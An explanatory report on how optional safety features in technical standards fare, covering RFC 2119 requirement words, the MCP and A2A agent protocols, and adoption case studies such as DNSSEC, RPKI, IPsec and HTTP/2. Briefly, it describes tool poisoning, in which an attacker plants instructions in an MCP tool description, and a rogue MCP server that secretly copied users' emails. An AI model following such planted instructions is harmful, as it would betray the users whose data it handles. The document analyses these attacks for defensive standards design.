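# How safety features fare when technical standards make them optional

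## What "optional" means in a technical standard

A technical standard is a published specification that lets products from different makers work together or reach a common level of quality. A protocol is a standard that sets rules for how systems format and exchange data. Email, web pages, phone calls and smart-home devices all use protocols, many of which include a security or safety feature that a product's maker may leave out or its operator may switch off. Whether such a feature protects anyone then depends on the separate choices of thousands of companies. Designers of protocols for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, now have to decide which protections to require and which to make optional.

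### Who writes standards, and why few can compel

Some standards are written by formal bodies that governments recognize, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), in which ETSI and other regional telecoms bodies pool their work, writes the specifications for mobile phone networks. Industry-led consortia, which lack official recognition, also write standards. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026), a comparison of internet and agent protocols, puts the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in this group, although it maintains most of the internet's protocols. A single company can also publish a protocol and hope that others adopt it.

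The IETF has very little formal authority. It has no members, and governments play no formal part. Anyone can join a working group, and the groups decide by rough consensus, which participants often signal by humming instead of voting. The results appear in a numbered series of documents called Requests for Comments (RFCs), which the IETF cannot force companies to follow. Bucknall and colleagues attribute the success of such protocols to soft power and network effects, meaning that each user gains more from a protocol as more people adopt it.

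Official backing does not guarantee uptake either. In the 1980s ISO and an arm of the International Telecommunication Union developed OSI, a rival to the internet's protocols, with the support of the European Community, national telephone administrations and large vendors such as IBM. Universities were already using the internet's protocols. By the early 1990s many of the committees working on OSI were coordinating that work by internet email, and the mandates for OSI faded.

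If an optional feature becomes mandatory, the requirement usually comes from someone other than the standard's writers, such as a legislature or a platform that rejects products without the feature. The European Union has a formal mechanism for this, called the presumption of conformity. When the EU officially cites a standard, authorities presume that a product meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

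### The two agent protocols

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools. Anthropic released it in November 2024 and a year later gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body it had set up with OpenAI, Google and others. In MCP, the host is the application the user runs, such as a chat assistant; the client is a connector inside the host; and a server is a program that offers tools or data, such as access to a company's files. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers in February 2026. When the MCP project released a new version of the specification on 28 July 2026, it reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

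Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that connects one agent to another. Google launched it in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026. In August 2026 it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP. The foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back the protocol. An agent publishes an agent card, a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card and hands over a task. *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols* (Rosenberg and Jennings, 2025) gives the example of a bank customer who asks to close every account. The personal-banking agent passes the job to a specialised closure agent, which the customer never talks to.

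### The requirement words

Standards writers use a few capitalised words to set the requirement level, or how binding an item is. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), usually cited as RFC 2119, defines these words. The IETF and many other organisations use its definitions, as do the MCP and A2A specifications. MUST marks an absolute requirement. MAY, or OPTIONAL, leaves the choice to the vendor, so one vendor may include an item because customers want it and another may omit it. SHOULD, or RECOMMENDED, falls between the two, and a vendor may depart from it for a valid reason in particular circumstances, after understanding and weighing the full implications.

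This makes SHOULD weaker in practice than it looks on paper. A maker who skips the feature after careful thought still conforms, but outsiders can rarely distinguish this from skipping it without thinking, which breaks the rule, because RFC 2119 does not require anyone to record a reason. The IESG (2025), the steering group that gives RFCs their final approval, asks writers to explain what goes wrong if a reader ignores a SHOULD, and rules out choosing the word merely to avoid committing to a MUST. Where the motive is compatibility with older products, the IESG suggests requiring the new method in all new products and recommending that they also accept the old one, possibly for a limited period.

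Drafters who already know the exceptions do better to list them in the form "MUST ... UNLESS", as a contributor to an IETF mailing-list thread, *Re: Question about BCP 14 / RFC 8174*, advises. This creates a conditional requirement, which applies only when a stated condition holds. For example, a standard could require authentication for every server that is reachable over the internet but exempt a program that runs on the user's own laptop. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets a looser condition. It makes authorization optional, and its detailed requirements apply only to implementers who choose to support it.

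Leiba (2017), in RFC 8174, *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words*, settled that the key words carry their defined meanings only in capitals and are ordinary English in lower case. Leiba added that a sentence can bind implementers without using any of the key words. The overview of the Model Context Protocol specification adopts the capitals-only rule and then states, in lower case, that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". A vendor could therefore read that sentence as a binding rule or as a statement of good intentions.

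RFC 2119 also allows these key words only where products need the behaviour to work together, or to limit behaviour that could cause harm. Two programs can exchange data without a human approving anything, so a MUST on human approval has to be justified as a way to limit harm. A MUST on recording activity is easier to justify, because the IESG now accepts the key words for operational requirements, including mandatory logging.

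### Mandatory to implement and mandatory to use

A MUST can apply to the people who build a product or to the people who run it. A feature is mandatory to implement when every conforming product must contain it, though the user may leave it off. It is mandatory to use when it must be switched on whenever the protocol runs. The IETF chose mandatory to implement as its general policy for security, and *Strong Security Requirements for Internet Engineering Task Force Standard Protocols* (Schiller, 2002, RFC 3365) explains why.

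The policy grew out of an April 1995 meeting in Danvers, Massachusetts, where the IETF discussed whether its standards should accommodate "export" grade security, which was deliberately weak to satisfy government export rules. The overwhelming consensus was to standardise the best security available, regardless of national policies. Over time the IETF broadened this "Danvers Doctrine" to mean that all its protocols should operate securely.

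Schiller argues that protocols themselves must secure communication between machines, because independent organisations run the internet's parts and no central authority provides security across the whole. Designers often objected that their protocol would only run in a protected setting, such as a company network with no outside connection. Schiller answered from experience that applications built for closed networks end up on the open internet, and by the time anyone notices, it is too late to add the missing protection.

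Schiller argued that whoever deploys a product should be able to disable a security feature, because some closed networks are safe and security processing can slow a system down considerably. The maker must still include the feature so that it is available when needed. Not every protocol needs every protection. Commands to a building's heating vents hardly need to be secret, for example, but the system should verify who sent them and that nobody altered them on the way.

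The argument has a gap, because if nobody can predict where a protocol will end up, nobody can predict where a particular installation will end up either. An operator who turns security off inside a company network may connect that network to the internet two years later and forget the setting. Schiller's policy ensures that the operator can turn security back on, but the operator still has to remember to do it.

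### Extensions, profiles and fallback

A feature can also be specified outside the main standard, as an optional extension that a product can omit and still conform. MCP's extensions are always opt-in and work only if both client and server support them. In A2A, an individual agent's card can mark an extension as required. The A2A project gives the example of an agent that accepts only messages bearing their author's cryptographic signature. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* says that a client must understand and comply with a required extension. Signing is still optional in the protocol as a whole, but anyone who wants to deal with that agent has to sign. A profile, which is a named selection from a standard's options that becomes compulsory for one sector or use, can do the same for a whole industry. For example, a health regulator could require signed messages between all hospital agents.

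Under RFC 2119, a product that includes an optional feature must be prepared to work with one that lacks it. Continuing without the feature is called fallback. Fallback is harmless when the feature is a convenience such as faster transfer, but when the feature is a security check, both products get only the protection that the weaker one supports. An attacker can exploit this by making a product that has the check appear to lack it. A fallback that an attacker causes deliberately is called a downgrade.

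MCP's login rules contain a small example of both outcomes. During login, a client receives a reply from an authorization server, the system that issues access rights. If the reply names the server that sent it, the client must compare that name with the one it expects. If the name is missing, the client rejects the reply when the server has declared in advance that it always includes its name, and proceeds otherwise. Someone able to remove the name from a reply would therefore go unnoticed if the server had made no such declaration.

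A conformance test checks whether a product does what the standard's text says. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project, for instance, reported a 100% pass rate for its official Ruby developer kit. A product can get a perfect score without any of the optional protections, because leaving them out is not a fault. Certification is a formal statement, often by a third party, that a product meets stated requirements. Those requirements can go beyond the standard's minimum, so a buyer needs to know which ones the certifier used.

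### From published to enforced

Uptake happens in stages, and it can be unclear which stage a single percentage measures. Suppose a thousand servers run a protocol with an optional caller check, in which the server requests cryptographic proof of each calling agent's identity.

| Stage | What the server does | Servers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Lists the caller check in its public description | 800 |
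| Enabled | Runs the check on incoming requests | 300 |
| Enforced | Refuses requests that fail the check | 60 |

A survey of public descriptions would show 80% uptake. But only 37.5% of the servers that list the feature run it, and only a fifth of those refuse requests that fail the check, so 6% of all servers enforce it (0.8 × 0.375 × 0.2). Out of 1,000 servers, 940 would let an impostor through, including 240 that would run the check and detect the false identity.

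Operators in that middle group may have good reason to check requests without refusing those that fail. Refusing them also cuts off honest callers whose software is out of date or badly configured, and a period of checking alone lets the operator identify those callers. But that period can last indefinitely. Under the email standard DMARC, for example, many domain owners publish policies asking receivers to take no action against mail that fails.

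The stages also differ in how hard they are to measure. Anyone can count published features by reading descriptions. To find out whether a server enforces its check, a researcher has to send it a request that should fail, which some operators would treat as an attack. The easiest figure to collect is therefore the one that makes adoption look best. The results also depend on whether servers are weighted by traffic. If the 60 enforcing servers handled half of all requests, enforcement would be 6% by server count and 50% by traffic.

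### Which safety features are at stake

Five features matter most for agents. Authentication verifies the claimed identity of a person, computer or running program. Limited permissions then restrict what the authenticated party may do. For example, an MCP server can accept an agent's credentials for reading files, refuse the agent's attempt to change one, and specify the extra permission the agent would need.

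Human confirmation holds an action back until a person approves it. Since July 2026 an MCP server can answer a request by asking for more input, and Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase plans to use this before a query that would delete data. An A2A agent can pause mid-task to ask for authorization. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, an agent-infrastructure project that Cisco leads, gives the example of an agent about to restart a live payments system. Activity records let people reconstruct what an agent did and on whose authority. The last feature is the ability to stop a running task. The A2A specification includes a cancel operation, but the server only attempts to cancel and may fail.

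These features guard against two dangers. Security protects against attackers. Bucknall and colleagues describe a case in which an attacker released an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark, built up trust over 15 versions, and then had it secretly copy users' emails to an outside address. Safety, in the narrower sense used here, protects against the agent's own errors. Rosenberg and Jennings regard inaccuracy and invented facts as unavoidable in systems built on language models, and want protocols that manage the resulting harm. Authentication can't stop a travel agent program from booking the wrong week, because the program has a genuine identity and valid permission. Requiring confirmation might prevent the mistake, and tight permissions would limit the loss.

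Some attacks depend on both the protocol and the model. In tool poisoning, an attacker plants instructions in a tool's description and relies on the model to follow them. This is one reason Bucknall and colleagues consider authentication and authorization essential for MCP but probably insufficient.

The difference also affects enforcement, because a server can reject a forged signature but has no comparable test for a mistaken booking. Nor can it easily tell whether anyone approved the request, since an ordinary MCP tool call looks the same whether or not the host asked the user first. MCP's overview leaves consent to the people who build the host applications because the protocol itself cannot enforce it.

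## Estimating whether an optional feature will be adopted

Making a protection optional means relying on enough companies to adopt it voluntarily. Whether they do depends largely on who pays for the feature, who benefits, and how much the benefit depends on what others do. A security feature in the internet's domain name system has been a test of these ideas for twenty years.

### Who pays and who benefits

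Security often fails because the party able to prevent a loss is not the one who suffers it. *The Economics of Information Security*, a 2006 review by Anderson and Moore, gives the example of cash machines. American banks generally had to refund a customer who disputed a withdrawal, unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could usually insist that their system was secure and the customer was mistaken or lying. Yet the British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud, because their staff knew that complaints would not be taken seriously and became careless.

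The same review cites Varian's observation in 2000 that a person might well pay $20 for antivirus software to stop a virus from wiping their own disk, but not to stop their computer from joining an attack on some company's website. Many optional protections for agents similarly benefit someone other than the party paying for them. For instance, the company running a server pays for detailed activity records, but the person who needs them may be a customer trying to find out what an agent did.

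Thaler and Aboba (2008), in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, drew on eight case studies and concluded that a protocol's early success depends mostly on meeting a real need and benefiting early adopters before the rest of the internet supports it. Technical quality and security mattered little at that stage. WEP, an early encryption scheme for Wi-Fi, was badly designed but spread widely because anyone could protect their own network by changing only their own equipment. Multicast between networks, which sends one stream to many receivers, saved bandwidth but failed because every router along the path had to support it and the main benefit went to applications rather than to the owners of the routers.

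SSH, a secure way to control a remote computer, was in the best position to be adopted. People use it mostly inside one organisation, so an organisation that switched got nearly the full benefit at once. Anderson and Moore say that IPsec, which encrypts internet traffic, overcame its slow start in the same way. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, are less positive about IPsec because companies used it for private connections to their own networks, which did nothing to spread it elsewhere. A caller check for agents could likewise be widely used among each company's own agents but little used between companies, where impostors are the bigger worry.

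### A threshold model

Ozment and Schechter turned the problem into a model, and a simplified version is enough for reviewing a draft. A party adopts when

s + e·n > c

where s is the benefit of adopting alone, e is the extra benefit if everyone else adopts too, n is the share who have adopted so far, and c is the cost. Take s = 1, e = 10 and c = 4. If everyone adopted, each party would gain 11 for a cost of 4. But the first adopter gains 1 for a cost of 4, so nobody starts. Adoption sustains itself only once n passes (c − s)/e, which is 0.3, and the first adopter needs a subsidy of more than 3.

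| Change | Threshold | First adopter's shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| None (s = 1, e = 10, c = 4) | 30% | 3 |
| Bundle the feature with something useful on its own (s = 2) | 20% | 2 |
| Provide free tools (c = 3) | 20% | 2 |
| Do both (s = 2, c = 3) | 10% | 1 |
| Double the benefit from others (e = 20) | 15% | 3 |
| Make it worth having alone (s = 5) | none | none |

Doubling e halves the threshold but leaves the first adopter just as badly off. People who argue for an optional feature often emphasize how good things will be when everyone has it. That is a claim about e, so it gives no one a reason to adopt first.

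A subsidy can end once enough parties have adopted the feature that others gain by joining without it. Suppose there are 1,000 parties and a sponsor pays each new adopter just enough to cover the shortfall between the benefit of joining and its cost. The first payment is a little over 3, the hundredth about 2 and the three-hundredth almost nothing, for a total of about 450. A sponsor who stops at 250 adopters has wasted the money, because the next party would gain only 3.5 for a cost of 4. Likewise, a mandate on part of this market has to cover more than 30% of the parties before any others will follow.

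### What the formula omits

The 30% threshold depends heavily on the formula's assumption that each new adopter adds the same benefit. Ozment and Schechter prefer a curve on which each new adopter adds less than the one before, with the benefit equal to the natural logarithm of 1 + Qn. If Q is set so that the benefit at full adoption is still 10, the threshold in the example falls to less than 0.1%. For other protections, the threshold rises. Anderson and Moore describe a city wall on which each family guards one stretch, so that the laziest family determines everyone's safety. With a protection like that, the benefit from others arrives only when the last party adopts. The first adopter's shortfall is 3 in all these cases, so it is a much safer basis for an argument than the threshold.

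Parties also differ in how much they gain from adopting. Suppose a tenth of them gain 5 from adopting alone, another tenth gain 3.5, and the rest gain 1. The first group adopts at once, which raises the second group's gain above the cost of 4, so the second group adopts too. At 20% adoption, the remaining parties would gain only 3, so adoption stops there. Strong adoption in the first year may therefore come only from the parties with the most to gain.

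For authentication, the cost also depends on n. Ozment and Schechter describe Bob, who receives an unsigned email that seems to come from Alice. He should reject it if Alice signs all her mail and accept it if she has never signed anything, but he can't tell which is true. Accepting unsigned mail means the signatures protect him very little, while rejecting it cuts him off from everyone who hasn't adopted. If losing contact with everyone would add 6 to his cost, the total cost is 4 + 6(1 − n), the threshold rises from 30% to 56%, and the first adopter's shortfall triples to 9. This is why so many operators publish or enable a check and never enforce it. Bob's problem disappears if he has a trustworthy way to look up whether Alice signs. MCP's login rule offers a small version of this by letting a server declare in advance that it always names itself.

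The formula also treats every party as free to decide, but some need another company's cooperation, and some decide on behalf of millions. The Internet Governance Project's *Do not complicate routing security with voodoo economics* (2011) criticized American research on secure internet protocols for concentrating on technology and operators' incentives and neglecting who has control over whom. That criticism applies especially to DNSSEC.

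### How DNSSEC works

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name such as www.example.com into the numerical address of a computer. The original design offers no proof that an answer is genuine, so an attacker who can intercept the request can send back the address of a different machine. DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC) add cryptographic signatures, which protect a user only if the owner of the name signs it and someone on the user's side checks the signature.

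Signing takes three steps.

1. The owner of example.com, or the company that runs its name servers, creates a pair of keys and signs the domain's records with the private one.
2. The owner gives a fingerprint of the public key, called a DS record, to the registrar, the company that sold the name. The registrar forwards it to the registry, which runs .com.
3. The registry signs the fingerprint and publishes it. The root of the directory does the same for the key of .com.

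Checking, or validation, usually falls to a resolver, a server that looks up names for many users and typically belongs to their internet provider.

1. The resolver starts with the root's public key, which comes with its software, and uses it to verify the key of .com.
2. It uses the key of .com to verify the key of example.com, and that key to verify the address.
3. If a signature is wrong or missing, the resolver refuses to answer, and the site appears to be down. If .com has no fingerprint for the name, the resolver treats the name as unsigned and passes the answer on.

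The last step solves Bob's problem because the registry's signed records show whether a name should have a signature. A resolver can therefore enforce the check without cutting off anyone who hasn't adopted DNSSEC. However, *A Survey and Evaluation Framework for Secure DNS Resolution* (2025) explains that most devices leave validation to the resolver, and that DNSSEC does not secure the link between the device and the resolver.

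### How far each half has spread

DNSSEC validation has spread much further than signing. The global validation rate reached 36% in 2025, while only 7% of domains had a signature that a resolver could trace to the root, according to *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) from APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region. *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (1 of 3)* (2026), from ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system worldwide, gives an estimate of 35.14% for validation at the end of February 2026.

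Signing also varies greatly by domain ending, according to figures from APNIC Labs, Whisper Security (a security company) and *Majority of Dutch domains and internet users have DNSSEC security* by SIDN, the registry for the Dutch ending .nl.

| Names | Share signed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level domains themselves (.com, .nl and so on) | 92% (2023) | APNIC Labs |
| Names under .com | 4.3% (2023) | APNIC Labs |
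| Names under .net | 5.3% (2023) | APNIC Labs |
| 209 million names under generic endings | 4.7% (2025) | Whisper Security |
| Names under .nl | nearly 60% | SIDN |

Validation varies by country. Slides from APNIC (2025) report validation rates of 95% in Iceland, 85% in New Zealand and 60% in India, and list Romania and Portugal among the places where providers had been turning validation off.

The protection looks even more limited when measured by traffic. TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026) reports data from Cloudflare, which runs one of the largest public resolvers. In September 2026, 10.36% of the queries Cloudflare received were for signed names, but only 0.54% were validated end to end, because few of the devices and intermediate resolvers that sent the queries requested DNSSEC data.

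The threshold model needs a change to fit these numbers. Signers benefit from validators and validators from signers, so each side's decision depends on the other's n. Ozment and Schechter compare this to video recorders and rental shops, each of which made the other worth having. By that logic, validation should have stayed low, because only a small share of names are signed. It rose because very few people had to decide. A 2026 post on CircleID, a site about internet infrastructure, attributes the rate largely to which public resolver an internet provider uses, and one setting covers all of that provider's customers. Signing required a decision for each of several hundred million names, and most remain unsigned even though a third of the world's users can check signatures.

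In 2006, Ozment and Schechter expected that government mandates for some users, bundling with other features and software subsidies would be enough to get DNSSEC widely adopted by those who stood to benefit. They were unsure only how quickly this would happen. The US government was already funding free software to sign and check names. But domain owners still had to look after their keys and get each key's fingerprint to the registry, and they risked taking their own site offline by mistake.

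### Registrars and discounts

Ozment and Schechter didn't see registrars as a great obstacle, because customers could switch between them cheaply and a single registrar offering DNSSEC would make it available to everyone. That was true in principle, but few people change supplier for a feature they've barely heard of. *Overcoming DNSSEC Islands of Security* (2025) summarises an earlier study of the 20 largest registrars. Eleven supported DNSSEC, of which eight accepted fingerprints through a website and three took them by email, which was insecure. Among .org names, 0.31% had a complete chain to the root, while more than 1% had deployed DNSSEC only in part. In many of those partial deployments, the owner had presumably done the difficult work and then got stuck on the administrative steps.

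Contracts haven't fixed this. ICANN's agreement obliges registrars to pass on fingerprints for generic endings such as .com. Yet at a June 2026 meeting of ICANN's security advisory committee, *SSAC Work Session (3 of 3)* (2026), members described registrars that require a special support request and others that refuse outright. Peter Thomassen had filed a complaint a few years earlier and received only an acknowledgement. Warren Kumari had reported at least three registrars and knew of no change. ICANN was entitled to enforce this requirement, so an optional feature that depends on an intermediary's goodwill starts from a weaker position.

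Money has worked better. The Dutch registry offered registrars €0.20 a year for each signed name, according to a presentation published by the German industry association eco. That is a trivial sum for the owner of one name, but a registrar with 500,000 names would collect €100,000 a year, and one that also runs its customers' name servers can sign them all in bulk. The registry targeted a few such companies, hoping the rest would follow. The presentation's chart shows signed names rising from 469 to 937,373, including one jump from 9,842 to 289,544 that looks like a large registrar turning on signing for all its customers. In terms of the model, the discount raised s for the registrars, which controlled whether names were signed, and the millions of name owners didn't have to do anything.

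The discount was not the only change that encouraged adoption. Around the same time, the Dutch government put DNSSEC on its "comply or explain" list, and a widely used name-server program began to support it. After the signed share of .nl passed the halfway mark, it grew by only one or two percentage points a year for four years, according to SIDN.

Paying for each signed name also invites careless signing. The Dutch registry deducted money for signing errors from the start and later tightened its terms. SIDN Labs' *DNSSEC metrics* explains that only names signed with secure, modern algorithms now qualify. It adds that researchers have often seen owners replace their keys incorrectly, which in the worst cases makes a domain briefly unreachable. Among signed names under generic top-level domains, Whisper Security reports that 57.9% use an algorithm it classes as "legacy". The terms of payment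 affect how well names are signed, so they need as much care as the amount.

Sweden and Czechia have also tried to reduce the work DNSSEC requires. APNIC lists .se and .cz among the registries that accept automatic updates, in which the domain publishes the fingerprint of its new key, signed with the old key, and the registry collects it without anyone filling in a form. Most of the registries on that list are in European countries where signing and validation are both common, although that alone doesn't prove that automation is the cause. Generic endings such as .com, which alone accounts for 42% of all domains, need ICANN's approval to use the method and still didn't have it in February 2026. Registries had handled the details differently, so the IETF's *Operational Recommendations for DNSSEC Delegation Signer (DS) Automation* now sets out a common practice.

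### Is DNSSEC still worth deploying?

The sceptics' best evidence is that informed organisations with ample resources have declined to adopt DNSSEC. Kumari told the ICANN committee that only 7% of the top 100 large organisations had signed, and attributed this to a judgement about risk rather than to difficulty. APNIC conceded in its 2025 slides that the case for validation is unclear to some internet providers. HTTPS already lets browsers detect an impostor website, which removes much of what DNSSEC would add for the web. CircleID's *OARC-40* (2023) suggests that encrypted connections to authenticated name servers could achieve a similar result to universal DNSSEC.

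Signing can also harm a site's operator. Lian, Rescorla and colleagues pointed out in *Measuring the Practical Impact of DNSSEC Deployment* (2013) that users behind faulty resolvers lose access to a signed site. A wrong fingerprint cuts off every user whose resolver validates signatures, for as long as resolvers cache it. APNIC describes new guidance that limits this period to between 5 and 15 minutes after a change, and says fear of longer outages has kept cautious operators from signing.

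Supporters reply that forged answers and hijacked traffic are real threats and that an encrypted connection protects against only some of them. It proves which server replied, but an attacker who has broken into that server can still alter the records. A DNSSEC signature made with a key kept elsewhere would expose the change. Mail servers also use DNSSEC, through an add-on called DANE. A domain publishes in its signed records which encryption certificate its mail server should present, so an attacker can't quietly strip the encryption. The number of domains using DANE for mail rose by more than 11,000 in the five months to February 2026.

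A rule change in March 2026 may matter more than either argument. Certificate authorities, which issue the certificates behind HTTPS, must now check DNSSEC wherever it is present before issuing a certificate, according to Taylor, in *DNSSEC Validation Enforcement for SSL Certificate Issuance*. A signed domain therefore gets some protection against an attacker who tries to obtain a certificate in its name, even if none of its visitors validate DNSSEC. This raises s, the benefit of adopting alone, which DNSSEC had always lacked. It also makes mistakes more serious, since a misconfigured domain may be unable to renew its certificate. A critic on the forum Hacker News replied that the authorities can't go further and require DNSSEC, because almost no domains are signed.

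On this evidence, signing is worthwhile for domains that handle important mail or would be attractive targets for a forged certificate, if someone competent manages the keys. An ordinary website gains little from signing, so its owner can reasonably wait for a registrar to sign the domain for free.

### Why routing security spread further

The internet consists of more than 78,000 independent networks, which use a protocol called BGP to announce the addresses they can reach. BGP has no built-in way to check these announcements. A network that announces someone else's addresses, through malice or a typing error, can pull in traffic from around the world. Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) lets the holder of a block of addresses publish a signed statement naming the network that may announce it. Other networks can then compare each announcement with the statements, a check called route-origin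 validation. The check classifies an announcement as valid, invalid or "not found", which means that no statement covers it.

*DNSSEC and Security Workshop* (Osterweil, 2026) reports that in March 2026, RPKI classed 61.3% of address blocks in IPv4, the older of the internet's two address systems, as valid, 38% as not found and 0.9% as invalid. Bucknall and colleagues note that RPKI's coverage passed half only recently. It is still several times the share of domains with DNSSEC. But the 61% counts published statements and doesn't show how many networks refuse invalid announcements.

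The model would not have predicted this lead. Andrei Robachevsky of the Global Cyber Alliance, a non-profit, told the ICANN workshop in March 2026 that routing is a classic collective action problem. A network's safety depends on what the others do even if it does everything right, and it can become safe without doing anything if all the others act. Several differences from DNSSEC probably explain the lead, though the evidence doesn't separate their effects.

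The most obvious difference is that far fewer people have to act. There are tens of thousands of networks, run by specialists, compared with some 380 million domains, most of whose owners have never heard of DNSSEC. Address holders also generally deal directly with one of five regional registries, so adoption doesn't depend on a chain of retailers staying interested. And a network that publishes a statement benefits as soon as a few large carriers start rejecting invalid routes, because those carriers handle so much of everyone's traffic. This means n can rise quickly when it is measured by share of traffic rather than number of networks.

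RPKI also does less than S-BGP, which would have had networks sign every step of a route. In 2006 Anderson and Moore named S-BGP and DNSSEC as secure protocols that still needed adopters. Route-origin validation checks only which network a route starts from. That leaves some attacks open, but it catches the common accident in which a network announces addresses that aren't its own, and networks can do it without changing BGP. Thaler and Aboba recommend narrowing a protocol's purpose in this way to make it easier to deploy.

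Peer pressure may have contributed. Since 2014, network operators have been able to join MANRS, an initiative that sets agreed minimum norms for routing security, provides training, and publishes measurements of whether members comply. Robachevsky considers the measurements important because they let operators see that others are doing their share.

### Questions for a proposed option

These cases suggest questions a reviewer can ask anyone who wants to make a protection optional. Several are adapted from questions Thaler and Aboba propose for new protocols.

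1. Who has to do the work, and does that party lose anything if it doesn't? If the loss falls on customers or strangers, assume low uptake.
2. What does the first adopter gain if nobody follows? When the answer is less than the cost, ask who will pay the difference, and up to what level of adoption.
3. Whose adoption does the benefit depend on? An agent that signs its messages gains nothing until the agents it talks to check signatures, so the proposal needs a plan for both.
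4. Which companies stand between a willing user and a working feature? For agents these could be the makers of host applications, hosting companies and tool directories. Any of them can do what the registrars did.
5. Can one organisation switch the feature on for many others? If so, a small payment or a little pressure in the right place may do more than a campaign aimed at everyone.
6. Can the receiving side tell a party that hasn't adopted from an attacker posing as one? Unless it can, operators will enable the check and never enforce it.
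7. What happens when somebody makes a mistake, and how quickly can they undo it? A feature that can take its owner offline needs a fast way back.
8. What do people use already, and what would the new feature add to it?
9. Which named companies have agreed to build it, and which customers have agreed to turn it on?
10. What level of enforcement, by what date, would count as failure? Thaler and Aboba allow an average protocol five to ten years before judging it. MCP had tens of thousands of servers after 15 months, so a drafter who waits that long will be trying to add the protection to a very large installed base.

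## Choosing between a requirement, a recommendation and an extension

If few companies would adopt a protection voluntarily, writing MUST in the standard may not be enough to change that. The requirement level is only one influence on what companies build and switch on, and in the four cases below it was often a poor predictor of what happened.

### IPsec: a requirement that many devices ignored

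IPsec protects internet traffic packet by packet, below the applications, so one mechanism could in principle secure everything a computer sends. The IETF required IPsec in IPv6, the successor to the internet's original addressing system. Supporters hoped it would replace a mix of security tools that people rarely configured properly. In *IPv6 Node Requirements*, Loughney (2006) listed what every IPv6 device needed and wrote that the IPsec architecture "MUST be supported".

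Devices had to implement IPsec, but nobody had to switch it on. Two devices need a shared secret key before they can use IPsec, and Loughney required only that devices let someone enter it by hand. Automatic key management was a SHOULD, and became a MUST only where a deployment needed features such as regular key changes. Typing in keys is feasible for a link between two offices, but not for a laptop that contacts hundreds of servers a day.

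Many manufacturers left IPsec out anyway. On a mailing list for European network operators, the engineer Fernando Gont described the MUST as mostly "words on paper". merike (2011) agreed that many IPv6 devices had lacked IPsec for years, and recalled a 2008 comment that the choice between MUST and SHOULD would make little difference to what manufacturers built. Beckman (2015), however, claimed that the vast majority of IPv6-capable devices had IPsec. These are engineers' impressions rather than measurements. Both views may be right, because a few operating systems run most computers, while many kinds of specialised equipment could have lacked IPsec. Neither claim shows how much traffic IPsec protected.

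Jankiewicz (2011) reduced the MUST for IPsec to a SHOULD in a new edition of the requirements, published that December. The stated reasons were that other security protocols, such as TLS and SSH, suited some uses better and that some sensors were too limited to run all of IPsec. Chown (2019) kept the SHOULD in the next edition.

The reduction probably did little harm, since TLS and SSH were already protecting applications. But it relaxed the rule for every device, even though hardware limits affected only some of them. People drafting a list of IPv6 requirements for network equipment wanted to keep IPsec compulsory for computers, routers and firewalls and exempt only low-power devices, which a conditional requirement would have done.

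### HTTP/2: optional encryption that browsers made compulsory

Browsers fetch web pages with a protocol called HTTP. HTTPS is HTTP inside TLS, which encrypts the connection and verifies the server's identity. HTTP/2, a faster version completed in 2015, grew out of an experimental protocol called SPDY. SPDY ran only over TLS, partly because equipment between a browser and a website can break a version of HTTP that it doesn't recognise, and encryption prevents this.

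After Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance of internet traffic in 2013, the working group agreed that the web needed more encryption but disagreed about how to get it. Nottingham (2013), the group's chair, set out the main proposals. One would have encrypted ordinary http:// connections without verifying the server, another added verification, and a third restricted HTTP/2 on the open internet to https:// addresses. The group reached no consensus on a mandate, so the final text explains how to use HTTP/2 both with TLS and without it.

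The developers of Firefox and Chrome had said all along that their browsers would use HTTP/2 only over TLS. Nottingham (2014), in *Strengthening HTTP*, argued that browser makers were the right people to impose such a condition. He reasoned that the IETF could not prevent employers or governments from monitoring traffic, and that if it tried, people who objected would stay on the old version of HTTP, develop competing protocols or subvert the new one in more damaging ways.

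By June 2015 all the major browsers had limited HTTP/2 to encrypted connections or appeared to be about to, according to dotat.at's *HTTP/2 Implementation Status* (2015). When a user later asked for unencrypted HTTP/2 in Firefox, Mozilla replied that it implemented new features only for secure connections. The 2022 revision of the standard, Thomson and Benfield's *HTTP/2*, deprecated the method for upgrading an unencrypted connection to HTTP/2 because it was "never widely deployed". Unencrypted HTTP/2 is still used where the server is already known to support it, and http.dev gives the example of back-end services calling one another.

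The browser makers could be strict because a site without TLS still loaded over the older HTTP/1.1, so users lost some speed but could still reach the site. For the same reason, the policy put only mild pressure on sites that didn't care about speed. Bucknall and colleagues report that half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted HTTP by default in 2017.

A working group that can't agree to require a protection can still require that those who use it do so properly, as the HTTP/2 group did with encryption. *TLS in HTTP/2* (daniel.haxx.se, 2015), a blog post by a participant in the group, explains that anyone running HTTP/2 over TLS must use TLS 1.2 or later, meet minimum key sizes and avoid two risky features, compression and renegotiation.

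### PKCE: an extension that became a general rule

OAuth lets a person give an application limited access to an account without sharing a password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) uses the example of a financial app that reads a customer's transactions. The customer logs in at the bank, the bank sends the app a short-lived code, and the app exchanges the code for an access token.

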